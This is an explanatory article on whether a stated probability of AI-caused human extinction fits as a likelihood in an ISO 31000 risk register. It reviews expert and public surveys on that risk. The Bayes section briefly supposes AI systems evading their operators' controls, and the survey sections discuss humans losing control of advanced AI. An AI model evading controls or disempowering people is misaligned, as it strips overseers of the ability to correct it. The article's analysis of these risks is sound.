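# Can a stated probability of AI-caused human extinction serve as the likelihood in a risk register?

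## What is a risk register, and what does each row record?

A risk register is an organisation's record of the risks it has identified, normally with one row for each risk and a column for how likely that risk is. Government departments, hospitals, banks and engineering firms keep them. People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have meanwhile taken to putting a figure on the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and anyone who keeps a register could copy such a figure into it. The row would look like this:

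| Risk | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 5% |

The 5% in this entry is a stated probability, informally called a p(doom). The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes a p(doom) as a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. AI researchers and people discussing AI safety online began stating one as shorthand, and the practice then spread to company executives and the press.

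### What the register is for

Organisations keep risk registers mainly to compare risks. A department has one budget and dozens of things that might go wrong. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for public bodies, points out that nobody can rank those risks or add them up without a common standard of measurement. Once managers can see which risks are the largest, they decide how to respond, make someone responsible for the response, and later check whether it worked.

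At Ireland's state auditor, a committee of three audit directors reviews the risk register every quarter, and the office then publishes its top ten risks online on a coloured chart called a "heat map" (Office of the Comptroller and Auditor General, *Office Risk Report*, 2023).

A risk register's format matters less than how it is used. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which is for public bodies that adopt AI products, includes a workbook where project teams can record their risks. Teams may use their own register instead, as long as they can see and update the risks, mitigations and owners in it. The bare row above does not meet even this modest requirement, because it has no mitigation or owner.

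### One complete row

Suppose that a benefits agency pays its claimants from a single data centre. The agency and its figures are invented, but the risk is an ordinary one: the British government added two risks to data infrastructure to its national register this year, one for a cyber attack and one for disruption, as the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains. Turned on its side, the agency's row might read:

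| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Ageing cooling plant; a single power supply |
| Event | The data centre shuts down for more than 24 hours |
| Consequence | 400,000 payments go out late; repair and overtime costs; complaints |
| Likelihood | 3% over the next five years, with existing controls |
| Existing controls | Backup generator; temperature alarms; nightly copy of the data to another site |
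| Inherent rating | Likelihood 5 × impact 4 = 20 |
| Residual rating | Likelihood 3 × impact 3 = 9 |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Treatment | Rent standby capacity at a second site by March |
| Review date | 1 December, then every quarter |

The terms in the upper half come from ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), the usual reference for risk management, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines a risk source as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. Here, the source is the cooling plant. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, in this case the shutdown. A consequence is the outcome of an event, in so far as it affects objectives. The late payments are a consequence because one of the agency's objectives is to pay people on time. ISO defines risk itself as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives",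 so every risk in a register is a risk to somebody's objectives, and a reader should be able to tell whose.

Source, event and consequence are easy to confuse. The UK government tells its departments not to write down a consequence as though it were the risk, because they would then have recorded a symptom without its cause. In one of the Orange Book's worked examples, the event is a failure to plan for the collapse of a supplier. It has four causes, including a failure to watch the supplier's finances, and four consequences, including higher costs and a failed service. A row that read "service failure: 5%" would not show which of many possible failures the 5% referred to. "AI causes human extinction" also omits the event. It gives only a source, AI, and a consequence, extinction.

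ISO defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, however that chance is determined or expressed. The agency's 3% is the chance of at least one shutdown lasting more than 24 hours within five years, assuming the present controls keep working as they do now. Changing any of these conditions changes the figure.

A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk. ISO says controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect, so the agency should record both that it owns the generator and when it last tested it.

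The inherent rating is for the risk without any controls, and the residual rating is for the same risk with the controls in place. Suppose the agency's engineers think a long shutdown would have a 30% chance over five years if there were no generator and no alarms. The controls reduce that to 3%, and the nightly copy of the data also reduces the impact. The gap between the ratings estimates how much the controls reduce the risk. If somebody entered the 30% in the residual column by mistake, the agency would conclude that its generator did nothing. If somebody entered the 3% in the inherent column, the agency might decide that it could manage without a generator. Practice varies. Neither label is among the eight terms that ISO defines, the Orange Book refers only to the risk remaining after controls, and the Office of the Comptroller and Auditor General publishes residual ratings on its heat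 map. So a reader cannot be sure whether an unlabelled rating is inherent or residual.

The last three columns are the owner, the treatment and the review date. The owner is the person or body accountable for the risk, with authority to manage it. The UK government's Orange Book lists the options for treatment: avoid the risk by stopping the activity, take more of it in pursuit of an opportunity, retain it knowingly, change its likelihood, change its consequences, or share it, for instance through a contract. Renting standby capacity changes the consequences, because the cooling plant is as likely to fail as before but fewer people would be paid late. The Orange Book also calls for a reason for the choice, the resources needed, a completion date and early warning indicators. Most of these will not fit in a table cell and usually go in a separate plan. The row needs a review date because all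 the other entries go out of date.

### The ISO 31000 process

ISO 31000 also sets out the process for producing such a row. The process begins with scope, context and criteria. The agency decides which of its activities to assess, considers the circumstances in which it works, and sets its risk criteria, the terms by which it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose it will tolerate a residual score of at most 8.

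Risk assessment comes next, in three steps:

1. **Identification.** Staff list what might go wrong, including things whose sources they do not control.
2. **Analysis.** They estimate the likelihood and the consequences of each event, and consider how well the existing controls work and how far they can trust their information.
3. **Evaluation.** They compare the result with the criteria. The data centre scores 9 against a limit of 8, so the agency has to do something about it.

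The agency then treats the risk, in this case with the standby site. If that lowers the impact from 3 to 2, the score falls to 6 and the agency can accept the risk. Monitoring and review then show whether the treatment worked, and recording and reporting inform decision-makers of the result. Communication and consultation continue throughout. In practice the steps are less orderly, and the UK government notes that organisations go through them repeatedly.

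An organisation sets its risk criteria before it estimates risks, because a percentage alone doesn't show whether a risk is acceptable. It may tolerate a 5% chance of a late payroll but not a 5% chance of a fatal fire. The UK government acknowledges in its AI toolkit that defining a risk appetite, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take, is widely thought to be the hardest part of managing risk, especially for AI.

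ISO 31000 makes none of this compulsory. It consists of guidelines, and ISO says that organisations cannot use it for certification. British public bodies have a firmer obligation, because they must follow the Orange Book's main principles or explain why they have not, but those principles leave the layout of a register to each body. The standard may also change. ISO's project page for *Risk management* lists a third edition, in committee draft, that will replace the 2018 version. Comments on the draft closed on 1 March 2026, according to the *Risk management* page of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia.

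ISO 31000 therefore has no rule that the bare row could break. The row's validity has to depend instead on whether the people who keep the register can compare it with their other risks, act on it, assign it to an owner and check it again later.

### A real likelihood scale

To compare risks, an organisation usually converts each likelihood into a score. Britain's national register is a good example of how. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out on 14 July, is the public version of the government's internal National Security Risk Assessment. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, and all of those on its main chart use one scale:

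| Score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Over 25% |

Each boundary is five times the previous one. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers the 2023 edition, defines the percentage as the chance that a given scenario occurs at least once in the assessment period. The Cabinet Office says the top band starts as low as 25% because everything in the assessment is fairly unlikely, so an even scale from 0 to 100% would put nearly all the risks in the bottom band.

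The UK government assesses the likelihood of non-malicious risks, such as floods and accidents, over five years. It uses two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because those threats can change much more quickly. This choice is defensible, but it means that two risks with the same yearly chance can get different likelihood scores because they are assessed over different periods. Suppose an accident and an attack each have a steady 2% chance of occurring in any year. The accident has about a 9.6% chance of occurring over five years, which scores 4, while the attack has about a 4% chance over two years, which scores 3.

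The score also depends on the scale. The UK government's AI toolkit uses a different one, on which anything under 5% is "rare" and scores 1. On that scale, the likelihood score for the agency's 3% chance of a shutdown drops from 3 to 1, the residual score drops from 9 to 3, and a risk that needed treatment falls comfortably within the limit, even though the engineers' estimate hasn't changed. Neither scale is wrong, since the toolkit's is for the everyday risks of a project and the other is for national emergencies, but a score copied from one register to another without its scale is close to meaningless.

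### From scale to matrix

The national register charts risks on a grid, with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. It scores impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. Likelihood also has five bands, so the grid has 25 cells, and each risk on the chart goes into one of them. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, which puts it near the corner for the most serious risks. For this edition, officials raised the impact of a water infrastructure failure to 5 after further analysis pointed to much more serious effects on essential services than they had expected.

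The UK government assesses each risk as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes. For the pandemic, this is an illness that causes symptoms in up to half of the population. The likelihood score of 4 applies to that scenario, not to pandemics in general. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office also rated its confidence in each score, taking into account the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it, and showed the uncertainty as lines extending from the dot on the chart. Two risks could share a cell even if one score relied on decades of data and the other on a few people's judgement.

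Older guidance for the national assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), lists grounds for leaving a risk out before it reaches the matrix. Assessors could drop a risk if it would not stretch central government, if its impact resembled that of a more likely risk already on the list, or if its description was too specific for them to complete parts of the assessment. They could also drop a risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring over the next one to two years (the document gives this as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small). A 5% risk would be well above that threshold if the 5% referred to the next two years. The bare row could more easily be excluded on the remaining ground, that assessors did not have enough evidence to assess the risk.

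## Does ISO 31000 accept a personal probability as a likelihood?

Yes, the 5% in the bare row would be a likelihood under ISO 31000 even if it were one researcher's hunch. In a note to the definition, ISO explains that "likelihood" covers the chance of something happening whether somebody determines it "objectively or subjectively, qualitatively or quantitatively", and whether they express it in general terms or mathematically.

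The benefits agency could therefore fill its likelihood column in several ways. It could calculate 3% from the records of similar data centres, or ask its chief engineer, who might say 3% from experience. It could also write "unlikely", either because the fault log shows few failures or because the engineer thinks so. All of these are likelihoods, even though some have much better support than others. The definition covers bad estimates as well as good ones, so whether anybody has good grounds for a probability of extinction is a separate question.

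Other ISO guidance fits this reading. ISO lists future expectations as an input to risk management, along with historical and current information. The final draft of its risk vocabulary (2021) describes uncertainty as a deficiency of information, and a personal probability is one way of expressing how much somebody knows. For methods, ISO refers readers to a companion standard, IEC 31010 (2019). Its catalogue of techniques begins with ways of eliciting views from stakeholders and experts, including surveys, interviews and the Delphi technique, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Even the railways, which have long accident records, use the same broad definition. ERA's *Likelihood*, a reference page from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces it, including the note on subjective estimates.

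A researcher's p(doom) can be both a risk perception and a likelihood in ISO's terms. ISO defines risk perception as an interested party's view on a risk, which reflects that party's needs, issues, knowledge, beliefs and values. A researcher who says "5%" in an interview may be expressing alarm, or loyalty to colleagues, as well as a judgement about chances, but a subjective likelihood can reflect those things too. ISO acknowledges that biases, perceptions and differences of opinion may influence an analysis, and asks organisations to document these influences and tell decision-makers about them. So the agency could adopt the researcher's 5% if it recorded whose figure it was and what went into it. Without that record, it would be presenting an outsider's perception as its own estimate.

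Guidance on emerging risks is stricter. ISO characterises these risks by their newness, insufficient data and a lack of verifiable information, and AI-caused extinction fits that description well. *ISO 31050 introducing the risk intelligence cycle for emerging risks* (2024), by the insurance broker WTW, quotes ISO as saying that early warning indicators can become data for systematic tracking once there is "the knowledge necessary to assign values" to things such as consequences and likelihood. This passage is about when tracking becomes possible and doesn't narrow the definition of likelihood, though a cautious risk manager could take it as a reason to watch the indicators for now and leave the likelihood cell empty.

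### The statistician's likelihood

ISO chose the word "likelihood" because English speakers often give "probability" a narrowly mathematical meaning. It wanted a word as broad as the equivalents of "probability" in many other languages, although "likelihood" also has a narrow mathematical meaning.

In statistics, the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis were true. Suppose the agency's cooling plant sets off three alarms in one month. A worn-out plant does this in 40% of months and a sound one in 4%. So 40% is the likelihood of the hypothesis that the plant is worn out, and 4% is the likelihood of the hypothesis that it is sound. The two figures don't add up to 100% because each is the probability of the alarms under a different assumption about the plant.

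To find the probability that the plant is worn out, the agency also needs to know how probable that was before the alarms. If it was 10%, Bayes' theorem gives:

$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.10}{(0.40 \times 0.10) + (0.04 \times 0.90)} \approx 0.53$$

The agency's register needs a figure like the 53%, which is about the plant, and a p(doom) is the same type of figure. Someone might think that if AI were on course to cause extinction, there would be a 90% chance of seeing AI systems evade their operators' controls. That 90% would be a likelihood in the statistician's sense. Entering it in the register would be a serious mistake, because such incidents might be almost as common if humanity were going to survive.

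### Why a likelihood is only part of a risk

The 5% qualifies as a likelihood, but the row does not yet describe a risk. A risk is an effect on objectives, and ISO notes that people usually express it in terms of sources, potential events, their consequences and their likelihood. The likelihood has to be the likelihood of something in the other three parts. The word "usually" allows other formats, but a percentage alone would be an odd one, because it would not show what was uncertain or which objective was at stake.

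Definitions outside ISO have the same structure. For example, OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm. It adds that some regulators use the likelihood of non-compliance as a proxy for the likelihood of harm. A reader who saw only a percentage could not tell which of these two likelihoods it referred to.

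Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, engineers who worked on nuclear safety, gave the best-known version of this idea in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They argued that anyone who asks about a risk is really asking three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One set of answers makes a triplet, consisting of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its consequences $x_i$. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

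$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}$$

The agency's single row could contain two triplets. For example, there might be a 2.5% chance that the longest shutdown lasts one to three days and delays 400,000 payments, and a 0.5% chance that it lasts more than three days and delays 900,000. These chances add up to the register's 3%, but the longer shutdown might need a different response.

Kaplan and Garrick accepted personal probabilities. They treated probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge, and distinguished it from frequency, which is how often something happens in repeated trials. They also offered the most favourable interpretation of the bare row. If an analyst orders the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities from the worst downwards, the resulting curve shows the chance of at least a given amount of damage. The 5% could be the point at the far end of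 that curve, the combined probability of every scenario in which AI causes extinction.

A total probability of AI-caused human extinction across all scenarios would be meaningful but difficult to use in a risk register. An organisation reduces a risk by acting on particular scenarios, and the total does not show which ones contribute most. It also excludes every outcome short of extinction, including a disaster that killed a billion people.

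### What ISO expects an analysis to cover

ISO 31000 describes the information that should accompany a likelihood in its clauses on criteria (6.3.4), analysis (6.4.3) and recording (6.7). These clauses are a reasonable test of whether a register entry is complete.

When an organisation sets its criteria, it should consider how to define and measure likelihood, how to deal with time, how to account for combinations of risks, and how much capacity it has. Combinations matter for the bare row because many registers already include pandemics. If an AI system helped somebody design a lethal pathogen, the resulting pandemic would belong in both rows, and adding the rows together would count it twice. Criteria also often reflect how large a loss an organisation could absorb, and no organisation could absorb human extinction.

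For risk analysis, ISO suggests considering the likelihood of both events and consequences, which can differ a great deal. The agency's 3% is for a shutdown, but the chance of late payments is lower because its engineers might restore the service before payday. In the bare row, the 5% seems to be the likelihood of the consequence. It could come from an event with a 50% chance of happening and a 10% chance of then leading to extinction, or from an event with those two probabilities swapped. The bare row doesn't show which, although the two cases might call for different responses. An organisation might concentrate on limiting the effects of the more probable event, but put everything into preventing the more lethal one.

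The same clause mentions time-related factors and volatility, the effectiveness of existing controls, and "sensitivity and confidence levels". Sensitivity is how far a result moves when an assumption changes. The agency's 3% might double if its generator failed to start one time in five, and a manager who knew this would test the generator more often. Somebody's p(doom) might fall from 5% to 1% if they assumed that governments would regulate AI strictly. That assumption would then be at least as useful to a decision-maker as the percentage. Confidence is how far to trust the estimate. The Cabinet Office rated confidence for each score in the 2023 national register.

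ISO also gives brief advice that applies directly to extinction. It warns that "Highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify", that this can be an issue when their consequences are severe, and that a combination of techniques generally gives greater insight in such cases. It neither tells organisations to leave these events out nor exempts the events from the rest of the analysis. One combination might be a Delphi exercise and a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to the conditions that would have to occur together to produce it. Both techniques are in ISO's companion standard. If the experts' overall figure was 5% but their estimates for the separate conditions implied 0.1%, they would know that the difference needed explaining, whereas a single p(doom) from one person comes with no second estimate to check it against.

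ISO 31000 is much less specific about recording. It lists no columns, only the record's purposes, which are to inform decisions, improve risk management and support communication with the people affected and those accountable. The agency could keep the supporting analysis in a separate file, as long as people who saw the 5% could find it.

### Guidance for AI, and the next edition

Two documents from 2023 adapt this approach to AI, and neither changes what counts as a likelihood. ISO/IEC 23894 keeps the ISO 31000 process and adds objectives and risk sources typical of AI, such as a lack of transparency or a high level of automation. It also recommends that organisations consider the impact on individuals and societies as well as on the business.

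The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats risk in its *AI Risk Management Framework* as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify, based on evidence such as expected use, past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. It also asks them to document risks they cannot measure, and cautions that a risk nobody can measure properly is not necessarily high or low. An organisation following the framework could therefore record AI-caused extinction as a risk without giving it a percentage.

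The third edition of ISO 31000 may change ISO's wording, but probably not before 2027. ISO started work on it on 11 October 2024 and began circulating the committee draft in January 2026. The next step is a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. ISO (2026) lists the drafts that went out for this vote in July, and ISO 31000 is not among them. Most of the July votes run into late September or October, and a further vote normally follows.

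ISO says the committee responsible for the standard also has a group working on societal risk management. That group's work may be more relevant to extinction than the revision, because ISO 31000 is about risks faced by organisations, and extinction is a risk to everyone.

### Marking the bare row

Here is the row "AI causes human extinction: 5%" set against the parts that ISO describes:

| Part | What the bare row contains |
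|---|---|
| Objective | Nothing |
| Source | "AI", with no indication of which systems or whose |
| Event | Nothing that identifies how extinction comes about |
| Consequence | Human extinction |
| Likelihood | 5% |
| Time horizon | Nothing |
| Existing controls | Nothing |
| Confidence and sensitivity | Nothing |
| Assumptions and disagreements | Nothing |
| Risk criteria | Nothing |
| Risk owner | Nobody |

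The most serious gaps are the missing event, time horizon and statement about controls, because without them nobody can tell what the 5% is the chance of. Two people could agree on the figure while one was thinking of the next ten years under present laws and the other of the next thousand years under any laws. If the row lacked only an owner and criteria, the 5% would still have a definite meaning. A manager could appoint an owner later, and the organisation, not the person who supplied the estimate, would set the criteria.

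ISO's definition of an event is broad enough to include extinction itself. If an organisation records extinction as the event, it has to state the consequence separately, in terms of its own objectives, and the row still doesn't show how AI would cause extinction.

None of this is a reason to delete the row. ISO says organisations should record a risk and keep it under review even when they have no way to treat it, and it lists further analysis as a possible outcome of an evaluation. A risk manager could reasonably keep the row, mark the likelihood as provisional, and ask whoever supplied the 5% what they meant.

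## What do the published probabilities say, and how far do they depend on the question?

The 5% in the bare row probably comes from a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, which released the results in January 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The median answer was 5%, but the question covered more than extinction, and a differently worded version had a median of 10%. Other published medians range from a fraction of 1% to 70%.

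### The survey behind the 5%

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues emailed people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions. In answer to one question, 1,321 estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question gave no time limit and no assumptions about laws or safety measures.

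The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Very high answers pull up the mean, but how extreme they are doesn't affect the median, which is the middle answer. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of these answers ran from 0% to 70%, so 5% is not a consensus. A manager could report the survey just as faithfully by entering the mean in the register, which is more than three times the median.

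The word "disempowerment" extends the question to futures in which people survive but permanently lose the power to shape what happens to them. A researcher who answered 5% might have meant 1% for extinction and 4% for disempowerment. No version of the question separates the two, so the survey has no figure for extinction alone, which is what the bare row is meant to record.

### Four questions for the same researchers

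Grace and colleagues used three versions of the extinction question, and no respondent saw more than one. The version above is the general wording. Another covered extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Among the 661 people who answered it, the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.

These results are the wrong way round, because extinction through losing control of advanced AI can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI in any way, which includes, for example, a terrorist using it to design a pathogen. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. Perhaps the narrower question drew higher estimates because a specific route to disaster is easier to imagine than an unspecified one.

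Another 655 people answered the general wording with "within the next 100 years" added. Their median was also 5%, and their mean was slightly lower, at 14.4%. Perhaps they thought that if AI destroyed humanity, it would do so within a century. Or they may have paid little attention to the time limit, in which case a survey figure "by 2100" or "within 100 years" is weaker evidence about timing than it seems.

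Grace and colleagues also asked about high-level machine intelligence, which means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents had to assume that it would exist one day and divide 100% among several kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. That mean is little more than half the mean for the general wording, even though this question assumes that the most dangerous technology arrives and allows for other terrible outcomes besides extinction. Dividing up 100% forces people to leave room for good outcomes, which they don't have to think about when asked only about extinction.

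The researchers' forecasts of AI progress were just as sensitive to wording. In the next round of the survey, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and the people who ran the survey say they are unsure of the reason.

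### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts carried out that next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers, and 2,052 (about 10%) replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people invited by mistake. On the general wording, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%, Portfolio reports. Across all three wordings, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less.

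Researchers' mean estimate rose from 16.2% to 18.3% in fourteen months, which suggests a much smaller change in their fears than the doubling of the median does. People presumably tend to answer in round numbers, such as 5% or 10%, with few answers in between. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, depending on the wording. Once that share passes half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%, even if only a few people in a hundred have changed their minds.

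The newer figure, 10%, dates from December 2024, more than eighteen months before AI Impacts published it. Anyone who updates the bare row to 10% should therefore date the estimate December 2024.

Portfolio also mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation or unemployment. But it suggests that few researchers would have brought up extinction unless asked about it.

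### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, used a more demanding method. The Forecasting Research Institute ran their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Over several months they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another.

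The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among domain experts, about eight times the 0.38% median among superforecasters. Individual answers differed far more. Across the two groups, the middle 90% of answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

The participants still disagreed after debating, even though they had incentives to persuade each other. But the most and least worried agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators, so much of their disagreement was about the more distant future or how to reason about it.

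The tournament's experts gave a probability of 3%, close to the AI researchers' 5%, but the experts were estimating extinction by 2100, while the researchers were estimating extinction or disempowerment at any time. One person could consistently give both estimates.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Karger and colleagues also surveyed members of the public and found that estimates could depend heavily on how people were asked to answer. When college graduates gave a percentage, their median estimate for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. Others, who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of low-probability events, gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

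Since 5% is 1 in 20, the first estimate is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues describe this experiment as a test of estimates of AI risk, but the two medians are for extinction from any cause. The difference is still a serious problem for the bare row, because if the public's answer can change this much with how the question is asked, neither answer is a firm belief that people already held.

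The examples may have acted as anchors, which are numbers that pull later estimates towards them even when they have little to do with what is being estimated. Someone who has just read how rarely lightning kills people is already thinking of odds of one in hundreds of thousands or millions, and may pick an answer in that range. If so, the experiment shows how to push estimates down, and 1 in 15 million deserves no more trust than 5%.

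Percentages can anchor people too, though. Most people see them in elections and weather forecasts, where nearly all the figures are between 1% and 99%. A person who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write "1%" because it looks like the smallest reasonable answer, and few people would think of writing 0.00001%.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them had the effect. A better design would have four groups: percentages with and without the examples, and "1 in X" with and without them. The examples could also include both common and rare events.

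The implications for the experts' figures are less clear. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some extent, although expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures, and took this as a sign that further examples would be unlikely to make those people's answers radically lower. This evidence is indirect, and nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would be to repeat the experiment with AI researchers. Even if the effect on them were a thousand times smaller, it would still change an estimate by a factor of 750, turning 5% into less than 0.01%.

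### Figures from individuals

Some of the best-known figures come from individuals, who can choose their own question. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The estimate is unusually clear because it specifies an outcome, a cause and a period. Yet the summary at the top of the same article refers to a chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives the longer period in a note to his essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

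Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, was more tentative. He told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable figure for the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, but also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported this as a 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans "potentially within a decade". This version omits Hinton's doubt and is ambiguous, because a chance that AI *could* kill everyone might refer to what AI will be able to do rather than what will happen.

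NDTV's article also includes a 10% estimate from a panel of more than 270 experts, but the estimate is for a catastrophe with over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards. A reader skimming the article could easily mistake this 10% for agreement with Hinton.

*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports two other estimates without a time limit, both from video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Without a time limit, readers can't tell whether Irving is more worried than Hubinger about the next ten years.

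Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), avoids percentages and argues instead that if anybody builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. A person who fully accepted this, but thought there was only a 20% chance that anybody would ever build such a system, would put the probability of extinction by this route at about 20%. The claim alone can't fill a likelihood column because it doesn't include the probability that somebody will build the system.

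### Who answers these questions

Low response rates matter if people who reply differ from people who don't. About nine in ten of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey did not respond. The respondents' mean was 18%. If the non-respondents' mean would have been 9%, the mean for everyone invited would have been about 10%. The 9% is hypothetical, and the non-respondents' true mean could just as well be higher than 18%.

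In 2023, Grace and colleagues described the survey only vaguely in their invitations, so that people with strong opinions about extinction would not be especially likely to open it, and offered $50 to encourage everyone else. They also checked for response bias and found none that would change the results much. Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust it is. These are good reasons to doubt that alarmed researchers dominated the sample, but they can't establish what the researchers who didn't respond think.

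The results also depend on who is invited. AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications, and leading AI companies have been publishing less in the venues it searches, so AI Impacts thinks their employees are probably under-represented. The Palisade interviews include such employees, but Palisade approached people through its own contacts, which tends to find those who are already worried. Members of safety teams are over-represented in its series, and Palisade says its sample isn't representative.

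Before the tournament ended, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Forecasting was already a serious pastime for many superforecasters, but the experts had to set aside months for an unusual project on human extinction. Those who stayed may have taken the subject more seriously than their colleagues did. If so, the experts' 3% is higher than a wider group of experts would have given, and part of the gap between experts and superforecasters comes from who stayed.

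People who have studied AI risk may give higher estimates because they understand the danger better, so a link between interest in the subject and a high estimate isn't necessarily bias. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Their low estimates might come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, though it's also possible that some people with high estimates entered the field because they were already afraid. A survey that records only a probability can't distinguish between these explanations.

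### An audience at Harvard

An extreme example of self-selection comes from a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

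About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys with answers that could be matched. The question used AI Impacts' general wording, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would go ahead "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range after it, reported as 50% and 70%.

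The talk explains only a small part of that 70%. The audience's median was already 50% before the talk, ten times the AI researchers' 5%. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The median rose by 20 points because it crossed a boundary between two wide ranges.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who attend an evening event about a book with that title are unlikely to be typical. They also point out that the word "unimpeded" may have raised estimates. The word excludes futures in which governments step in, so a respondent who expected strict regulation could consistently have answered 5% to AI Impacts and 50% at Harvard. The answer ranges may also have had an effect. Only one of the seven covered probabilities under 5%, so someone who thought the chance was one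 in a million had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 4%.

Before the event, people in this audience who knew more about the subject did not give significantly higher or lower estimates. Afterwards, those who already knew the arguments well gave lower estimates on average than newcomers, because the newcomers had raised theirs more. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but ten people are too few to show much.

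### Asking a language model

A manager who needs a likelihood might also ask a chatbot. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models, the type of system behind chatbots, AI Impacts' question in its general wording. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, far narrower than the researchers' range of 0% to 70%.

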